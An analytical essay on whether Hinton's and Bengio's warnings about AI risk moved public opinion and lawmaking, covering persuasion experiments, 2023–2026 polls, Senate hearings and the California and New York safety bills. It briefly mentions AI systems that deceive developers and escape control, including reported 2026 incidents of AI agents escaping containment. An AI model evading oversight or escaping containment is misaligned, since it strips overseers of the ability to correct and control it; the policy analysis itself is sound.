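Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops. In 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he had been wrong. Lyons and colleagues showed video of his speech to 727 American adults in the spring of 2017. (Their main analysis covers 597 of them, while the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* gives the total as "more than 650".) Each person watched one of three clips, chosen at random:

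- In a 90-second clip, Lynas simply described the benefits of GM crops.
- In an 83-second clip, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones.
- In a clip of 3 minutes 15 seconds, he also explained how he had changed. He had noticed that he defended science on climate change while his movement rejected it on GM crops, and this led him to read the research.

The participants then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would eat it and whether they would support a ban. After that, they rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments on seven-point scales.

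Both conversion clips raised the rating of his arguments by 0.28 points compared with the plain clip, but neither significantly raised his credibility. Each extra point of argument strength went with a rise of 0.53 in favourable attitudes to GM food. Lyons and colleagues therefore estimated that conversion improved attitudes by about 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53) by making the arguments seem stronger, a small effect equal to a fifth of a standard deviation. The detailed account did no better than the brief one.

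Lyons and colleagues conclude that conversion messages work because of strong arguments, not costly signals. Their evidence against costly signals is weaker than this suggests. All three groups saw a title card saying that Lynas had written two books on climate change, and then heard him support GM crops. That support is already surprising from an environmentalist, and 54 per cent of the people who saw the plain clip said he had changed his mind. If changing sides made him more credible, the plain clip probably gave him some of the same benefit, so comparing the clips would understate the effect.

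The evidence for argument strength has problems too. Participants reported their attitudes before they rated the arguments, and one rating item asked whether an argument had "helped me feel confident about GM crops". Someone who already liked GM food would probably have rated the arguments highly, so the 0.53 may partly reflect earlier opinions. The remaining effects of the conversion clips were slightly negative, though not significantly so. Adding the effects together gives overall gains in attitude of only about 0.08 for the short clip and 0.13 for the long one, and Lyons and colleagues report no separate test of these totals.

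It is also unclear how much the conversion contributed. A speaker who had always supported GM crops could list and rebut the same myths, and earlier researchers had found such rebuttals persuasive on their own. A fourth clip with such a speaker would have isolated the effect of the conversion.

### Whether the result applies to AI

Lynas, a writer and activist, asked his audience to accept what most scientists already said about GM crops. Hinton was among the most eminent scientists in his field, and he disagreed with colleagues as prominent as LeCun. Since Lynas appeared in every clip, the experiment didn't test whether a speaker's eminence matters. Hinton may already have been so credible that changing his mind added little, or people may take more notice when an expert admits to a mistake about his own subject.

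Lynas also moved from alarm to reassurance, while Hinton and Bengio moved the other way in 2023. Lyons and colleagues warn that a change from supporting something to opposing it might work differently. Bengio's renewed optimism in 2026 is closer to the kind of change they tested. The clips described a change of belief but no resignation, so Dutton's experiment matches Hinton's case better in that respect.

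The audiences may have been more alike. Only 8 per cent of the participants said they knew a lot about genetic modification, and 19 per cent rated the issue very or extremely important. Many people probably knew just as little about existential risk from AI in the spring of 2023. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the study made him more optimistic about changing minds on issues "that haven't been totally polluted by ideology".

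If the argument matters more than the speaker, headlines about Hinton may have persuaded fewer people than their number suggests. Participants in the Lynas experiment listened to his reasons for more than a minute. Someone who saw only that the "godfather of AI" had quit Google learned that he was worried, but not his reasons, such as digital copies that share what they learn and systems that set their own subgoals.

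Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the speaker of a warning about existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly gave AI experts a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or one from a WIRED article that avoided existential risk. They chose Russell partly because he is a highly esteemed expert, and Aschenbrenner for his vivid scenario. Because each text had a different author, a difference in the experts' reactions could be due to the author or the text.

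A better design would use four versions of one text, describing the speaker as either eminent or unknown, and as either a recent convert or someone who had always been worried. If changing one's mind has an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, as in the Lynas estimate, researchers would need about 800 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. They would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a difference that large between the effects for eminent and unknown speakers. Experiments of that size on AI warnings already exist, but they vary the message and not the speaker.

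### How people respond to warnings of extinction

Reading about the dangers of AI can change some opinions within an hour. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little effect. But the researchers also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. The packet apparently included a news story about Hinton leaving Google.

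These readers came to see AI's effect on society less favourably. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324, meaning the answers were that many times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, but the questions about it differed before and after, which could account for part of the change. The result was inconclusive for opinions on whether people might lose control of AI, which was Hinton's main warning.

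A live audience also became more worried after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

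Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered theirs. Soares spoke as an established advocate, not a convert, so a speaker may not need a change of mind to persuade people who are new to the argument. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with it afterwards. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and Soares was evaluating his own talk.

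*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about warnings in general. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

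The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
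| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose, except for a fall of 0.42 in May that narrowly missed significance after correction. That fall would have supported the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, but it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group in June, people still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

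Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. Survey participants can rate every danger highly without having to choose among them, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments therefore don't test the claim that discussion of existential risk diverts regulators.

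### Whether warnings lead people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

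Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and were worst or second worst in most demographic groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. On jobs and children, messages that stated a concrete risk did better than appeals to consensus. The weaker results for appeals to consensus are discouraging for campaigners who rely on lists of eminent signatories, but the researchers didn't test a warning from a named scientist.

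The method measures only relative appeal, so a message that comes last can still move some people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single weak one could lower the whole theme's result. A badly received message about a chatbot therapist did this to the mental health theme, and a weak message could have done the same to existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the extinction statement came out, but from a very low base. This suggests that the statement prompted more of these searches than Hinton's resignation four weeks earlier, but the statement contained the word "extinction", and people curious about Hinton would more likely have searched for his name. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose with news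 coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Google scales each graph to its highest point, so the 2025 surge makes earlier movements look flatter.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors come from a campaign agency and a think tank. They have an interest in showing that campaigns like theirs work. But they say warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act, so they were reporting that the message that persuaded them fails with most other people. Their test also predates the summer 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped containment. They had argued that loss of control fails to engage people partly because nobody has experienced anything like it, which is less true now.

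### What polls recorded from 2023 to 2026

Polls cover whole populations over several years, but small differences in wording can produce large differences in results. In July 2023, YouGov put the text of the extinction statement to 1,001 American voters, and 70 per cent agreed with it, according to Kestin and Soares. Yet YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that in the same year only 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. Many people evidently thought preventing extinction deserved priority without being worried about it themselves.

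The figures from September 2026 vary as well. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a headline figure of 63 per cent. Quinnipiac's figure is close to the July 2023 figure but far above YouGov's 2023 figures, so concern appears either to have barely changed or to have risen hugely, depending on which 2023 poll is used for comparison.

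Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the January result, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports the February one. YouGov (2026) asked in May. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report the October poll, by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

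| Poll, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January (registered voters) | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | not given |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | not given | 2% | not given |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October | 64% | 27% | 8% | not given |

The February and October figures look almost identical. But leaving out people who were not sure raises February's figure from 63 to 75 per cent, and concern then seems to have fallen by October. The polls can't settle whether concern fell or held steady. A clear majority already thought AI was moving too fast months before the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September.

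In the October poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people can worry about both kinds of harm at once. Alarm also does not mean support for a complete halt. Quinnipiac found that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

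### Why a poll trend cannot be credited to one speaker

Commentators often attribute poll results to whoever has been in the news. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings. However, 74 per cent of respondents to the September Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might still believe a company chief who warns about his own product, because the warning seems to go against his own interests. They might equally have been reacting to the runaway agents, or to Hinton and Bengio, who had been giving similar warnings for three years.

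Unlike experiments, polls have no control group that missed Hinton's warning. Pollsters also rarely ask whether a person had heard of Hinton, used ChatGPT or seen the pause letter. The July 2023 poll is also a flawed baseline, because its results would already reflect any immediate effect of Hinton's announcement.

One person's effect may also be too small for a poll to detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fifth of American adults heard Hinton's warning and that one in ten of them became newly concerned. National concern would rise by 2 percentage points, which represents millions of people. But two polls of 1,000 people each can differ by about 4 points from sampling error alone, so the rise could go unnoticed in the trend.

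A survey already under way on 1 May 2023 would allow a better test, because researchers could compare people who answered just before the Times report with people who answered just after it. They would need many interviews on each day and would have to allow for differences between early and late respondents. As with news coverage, they would have only the three days before the White House meeting, too few to show a lasting change.

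Over the longer term, concern about AI has split along political lines. YouGov found that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity had risen from 42 to 61 per cent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives was almost unchanged at 44 per cent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported another poll from that month, in which 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

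Liberals and conservatives had the same three years to hear Hinton and Bengio, so the warnings alone can't explain the split. Liberals may have trusted the scientists more, or seen more coverage of them. Party leaders probably contributed too, since President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. The parties are much closer on the pace of development. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

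## Hearings and bills in the United States, 2023 to 2025

Legislators leave fuller records than poll respondents do, so researchers can use process tracing on hearing transcripts and bill drafts to separate effects that are easy to confuse. A scientist might get legislators to discuss a danger without changing any bill, or get a proposal into a bill that never becomes law.

### Two Senate hearings, ten weeks apart

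In 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They held their first hearing on AI oversight on 16 May, fifteen days after the Times reported that Hinton had left Google. The witnesses were Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery, who was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had long criticised deep learning as unreliable. The transcript covers almost three hours and contains no mention of Hinton or Bengio (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

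The senators gave other reasons for their interest. Hawley said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Several said that Congress had acted too late on social media. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of software imitating his voice and reading remarks that ChatGPT had written.

Existential risk hardly came up. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant job losses, which Blumenthal called his own "biggest nightmare". Marcus pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most, and Altman replied that his industry could cause "significant harm to the world". Towards the end, Marcus said that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk".

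The pause letter had got the senators' attention, but its central request was making no progress. Hawley brought it up as the work of people "from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk". Marcus had signed it, but told the senators he had taken it "spiritually, not literally" and wanted to draw attention to the problems. Altman preferred safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing," and Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait.

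Bengio testified at the second of these hearings, on 25 July, with Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. All three had signed the extinction statement. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024) records that Blumenthal opened this time with machines that replicate themselves and escape control. He spoke of "human extinction" and "an existential threat", and again mentioned job losses. In *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worry about extinction, reported that the hearing had dealt with the subject "a surprising amount".

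Blumenthal's emphasis had therefore changed within ten weeks, probably partly because of the scientists. He said that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced his fears. But he also said that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept telling him AI was "scary", and that the image of a machine out of control held their attention. The choice of witnesses also made testimony about extinction predictable, because three had signed the extinction statement. The transcript doesn't explain who chose them or why.

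Any effect of Bengio's change of mind in particular is harder to find. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers now expected human-level AI much sooner than before, but no senator asked him about this. Blumenthal cited his scientific achievements and awards when introducing him, and later told the panel, "I think all of you agree we're not decades away." Bengio answered that it might take a few years but could also take a couple of decades.

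No senator mentioned Hinton in July either, but Bengio mentioned him when repeating his question about open-source software, which anyone may copy and alter. Hinton had asked whether you would allow open-source nuclear bombs if nuclear bombs were software. Blumenthal found the comparison apt and said he had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer.

The clearest citation of Hinton came from Representative Don Beyer of Virginia. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes him as saying that while thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" worried about the end of humanity, Congress could not afford to ignore it, even at odds of one in a thousand. Beyer was already interested in AI before Hinton's warnings, having enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in 2022, but he cited Hinton as a reason to take a small probability seriously.

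### What Bengio asked for, and what became of it

Bengio told the Senate that organisations developing powerful AI systems should have to hold a licence, evaluate harm and allow independent audits. He wanted at least as much investment in safety as in making AI more capable. Because he expected some people to break any rules, he also proposed secure, non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to work on defences against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that act against human interests and escape control. He estimated that good regulation might reduce the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but did not explain the calculation.

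During questions, he also proposed a single US agency that could coordinate with other countries and update the rules as the technology changed. He asked governments to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, since anyone can cheaply adapt a released model for propaganda. He also suggested ethics boards for AI research at universities, identity checks for social media accounts, and penalties for "counterfeiting humans" as severe as those for counterfeiting money.

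Few of the main requests were new to the subcommittee. Altman had already proposed licences, and Senator Lindsey Graham had compared them to the permits needed for nuclear power plants. Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill to create a digital regulator in the House the year before. Russell told the senators in July that he supported ideas they had "discussed", including licensing and a national agency.

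Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law in September 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The table compares Bengio's main requests with both documents.

| Bengio's request, July 2023 | Who had raised it in May | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for developers of powerful AI | Altman, Graham | Yes | No |
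| A single US agency for AI | Altman, Marcus, Graham, Welch | Yes | No |
| Independent audits | Altman | Yes, by the new agency | No, but companies had to report their own test results |
| As much investment in safety as in capabilities | Marcus, without an amount | No | No |
| Allied laboratories to defend against rogue AI | Marcus proposed a global safety body modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory | No | No |
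| No more releases of large pretrained models | Nobody | No | Only a consultation |

The requests that made it into the framework were those that other people had made before Bengio. His support may have strengthened them, because a company chief who asks for licences could be trying to keep out smaller competitors, and Bengio had no such motive. But the framework would probably have been much the same without him. Hawley's contribution is easier to trace. In May he proposed that people harmed by AI should be able to sue the companies, in June he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to allow this, and in September the framework included the idea.

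The best evidence of Bengio's influence is in Blumenthal's opening statement in July. In May Blumenthal had been cautious about a new agency, warning that companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked money and scientific expertise. By July he had concluded that the country needed an agency, and he wanted it to fund "countermeasures" against AI that people could not control. Bengio used the same word for the same purpose in his testimony, which Blumenthal had read in advance. The idea didn't get into the framework, which Congress never passed.

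Biden's order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, and created no licences or agency. Its definition of the most worrying models included those that could evade human control through deception. This was one of Hinton's and Bengio's central fears, although Altman had also told the Senate in May that companies should test whether a model could copy itself and escape.

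Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain had also given the president plenty more to worry about.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, organised nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums. Bengio and Russell attended one on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023, as did Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who thought such fears were greatly exaggerated. Biden had signed his order five weeks earlier, so the meeting could not have influenced it. Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024. They recommended spending $32 billion a year on AI research and development but did not recommend licensing. In a passage that Wasil and Durgin quote, they asked Senate committees to define artificial general intelligence and assess how likely it was and how much risk it would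 bring. Eminent scientists had helped make this a respectable question for the Senate, but the senators postponed any decision about it.

### Others who had Congress's attention

Congress's interest in AI was growing well before ChatGPT. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the Congress of 2019 to 2021 mentioned AI more than three times as often in its bills and reports as the previous Congress, and 173 pieces of legislation dealt with the subject. The July 2023 hearing was the Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *The Future is Here* (2023). In Bloomberg Law's August article *AI Influencers Pound Capitol Hill Hallways to Shape Legislation* (2023), Senator Todd Young said that he and his colleagues were visiting "hundreds of people", and with that many advisers, few senators probably knew which ones had changed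 their minds.

Company chiefs had access to lawmakers outside the hearings. Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, attributed Altman's friendly reception in May partly to a private dinner with lawmakers, in the institute's *Congress is racing to regulate AI*. The transcript partly supports her, since Blumenthal referred to private conversations with Altman, and Booker said that Altman's values had impressed him when they talked. No one in either hearing mentioned such contacts with Hinton or Bengio, though senators may have met them without saying so.

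Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six hearings the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She classified the witnesses and looked for shared narratives about AI and its regulation. She reports that most participants represented the technology industry, and that they used these narratives to argue for some kinds of regulation and to make others seem infeasible or even anti-American.

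Leach is a critic of the industry who thinks the term "artificial intelligence" promotes a misleading view of the technology, and a researcher with other sympathies might read the same testimony differently. The first two hearings were also more balanced than her overall description suggests, since three of the six witnesses were academics, though one of them, Marcus, had also founded AI companies. But her study points to a problem with crediting the scientists, because Bengio and Altman both asked for licences, and a senator who supported licences could have been following either of them.

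Senators also took different things from the same testimony. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal presented Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI" and put election security first. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), concentrated on large technology companies, supply chains and jobs moving abroad. Hawley had spent much of the hearing on these subjects and had told the witnesses that his priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security.

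Legislators who accepted that AI might be catastrophic often worried about people using it to make weapons rather than about AI pursuing goals of its own. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 proposal in which Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King warned that AI could help terrorists or foreign adversaries make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Amodei had made the biological version of this argument in July 2023, when he told the subcommittee that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. The threat of enemy weapons fits Congress's existing work better than the threat of AI with its own goals. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such views were.

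Concern about existential risk did last. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Dave Min, reports that discussion at a House roundtable in April 2026 "took a turn toward the existential", although members also talked about government data and fake pornography. But most of the routine work was on other subjects. R Street, a free-market think tank that reviewed congressional hearings in 2025, found members pressing federal agencies to modernise their computer systems and worrying about privacy and security when the government uses AI.

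### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, co-sponsored the bill through its lobbying arm. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill publicly, which makes it the best test of whether their support could get a law passed.

The bill covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan and publish a version of the plan. The developer would then have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.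 The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable.

The bill also required yearly outside audits, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who reported dangers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. If a violation caused harm, the state's attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

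In August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill, which they called the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. But scientists of similar standing opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet collection that Hinton's students used in their 2012 breakthrough, argued in Fortune that developers shouldn't be liable for what other people did with their models. She also feared that the shutdown requirement would deter companies from releasing the open models that universities depend on. Bengio replied in the same magazine.

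Ng objected to regulating a general-purpose technology and said that the law should deal with harmful uses instead. He compared AI to an electric motor, which somebody can put in a blender or a guided bomb. Bengio's side replied that a motor doesn't become more dangerous as its designer improves it, while a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether such models were near. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought they were not, and warned that regulating research and development would be disastrous for the field.

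Some of the critics had financial interests at stake. Meta lobbied against the bill, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another opponent, had invested in Li's company, World Labs. These interests don't make their arguments wrong, and Li's concern for university research was consistent with her long record of asking for public computing resources. The main effect on politicians, though, was that the views of eminent scientists no longer gave them a reason to vote either way. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li when she came out against the bill.

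The amendments in mid-August mostly addressed the critics' objections. Wiener dropped a proposed state agency for advanced models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Wiener said he had accepted several changes that Anthropic had requested in a detailed letter. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The scientists had endorsed the bill more or less as it stood, while Anthropic got the wording changed within weeks by raising precise objections.

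Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of large models, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

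Newsom's argument about small models was an odd reason to reject the bill, since the obvious remedy was to cover more models. He also wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which may have mattered more to him. Twelve days before the veto, he had told a business audience that he worried, as Li did, about a chilling effect on open-source developers. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help the state design better rules.

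The outcome is also evidence against critics' fear that talk of extinction would crowd out action on present harms. California enacted laws on present harms that year, while its main bill on catastrophic harm failed. Newsom said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, including measures against deepfakes.

### From the veto to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Li led the expert group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final report in June. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that governments protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts be able to check companies' claims. They also advised legislators to prepare for dangers that nobody had yet observed.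 The draft's outside reviewers included Bengio and opponents of SB 1047.

Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and he expanded it in the summer to follow the report's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

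| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
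| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 10 to 30 per cent of the cost of computing power for training | $1 million per violation |

In SB 53, Wiener kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of its requirements to prevent harm. Under SB 1047, a company whose violation caused harm could have been fined $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing power, and more for a more expensive model. SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million regardless of the model's cost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety plans of some kind, so the law mainly stopped them from quietly ending the practice or departing from their plans.

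The California law still covers some of the scientists' concern about losing control of AI, a scenario Bengio had dismissed seven years earlier. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user, and developers must report it if a model deceives them in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

It is uncertain how much of this depended on Hinton and Bengio. The Center for AI Safety might have found a legislator without them, but it would have lacked its best-known signatories. However, the law Newsom signed followed the recommendations of a group led by one of their opponents. Their support probably helped a strong bill pass the legislature, and Newsom's need to act after vetoing it then helped produce a weak law. If so, they influenced the law indirectly, though a modest transparency law might have passed anyway.

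New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, again with the support of Hinton and Bengio. That version required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed changes dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but kept the 72-hour deadline and added an office to oversee developers.

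### The federal turn of 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In June his administration changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up to test advanced models, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, but this order's $10^{26}$ threshold survived because legislators in California and New York had copied it into their own bills.

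Support for licences also faded. In May 2025, two years after recommending licences to Blumenthal and Hawley, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". Bengio still supported licences, so any senator who had backed them in 2023 because a respected scientist did still had that reason in 2025. The drop in support suggests that the companies' agreement had mattered more than Bengio's, although the change of president and the fear of falling behind China would have weakened support anyway.

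Blumenthal and Hawley continued to work on AI legislation, and in September 2025 they introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy programme, which would test them for dangers including loss of control. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

Republican leaders tried instead to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The provision would have blocked SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either became law. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

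Judging from the debate, the vote seems to have had causes other than scientists' warnings about AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee led the effort to remove the provision after a compromise with its supporters broke down. She wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, and had raised both subjects at the hearings in 2023, when she asked Altman about songs in the style of Garth Brooks and told Amodei about the harm that social media had done to young people. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties also objected to losing their powers. Laws on catastrophic risk survived because they were in the same category as more popular laws on deepfakes and child safety.

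In the autumn, supporters of the ban tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to threaten some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order could not repeal state laws, but in it Trump also asked officials to draft a national law that would override them, with an exception for child safety rules but none for rules on catastrophic risk.

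## Famous scientists and little-known insiders compared, 2024 to 2026

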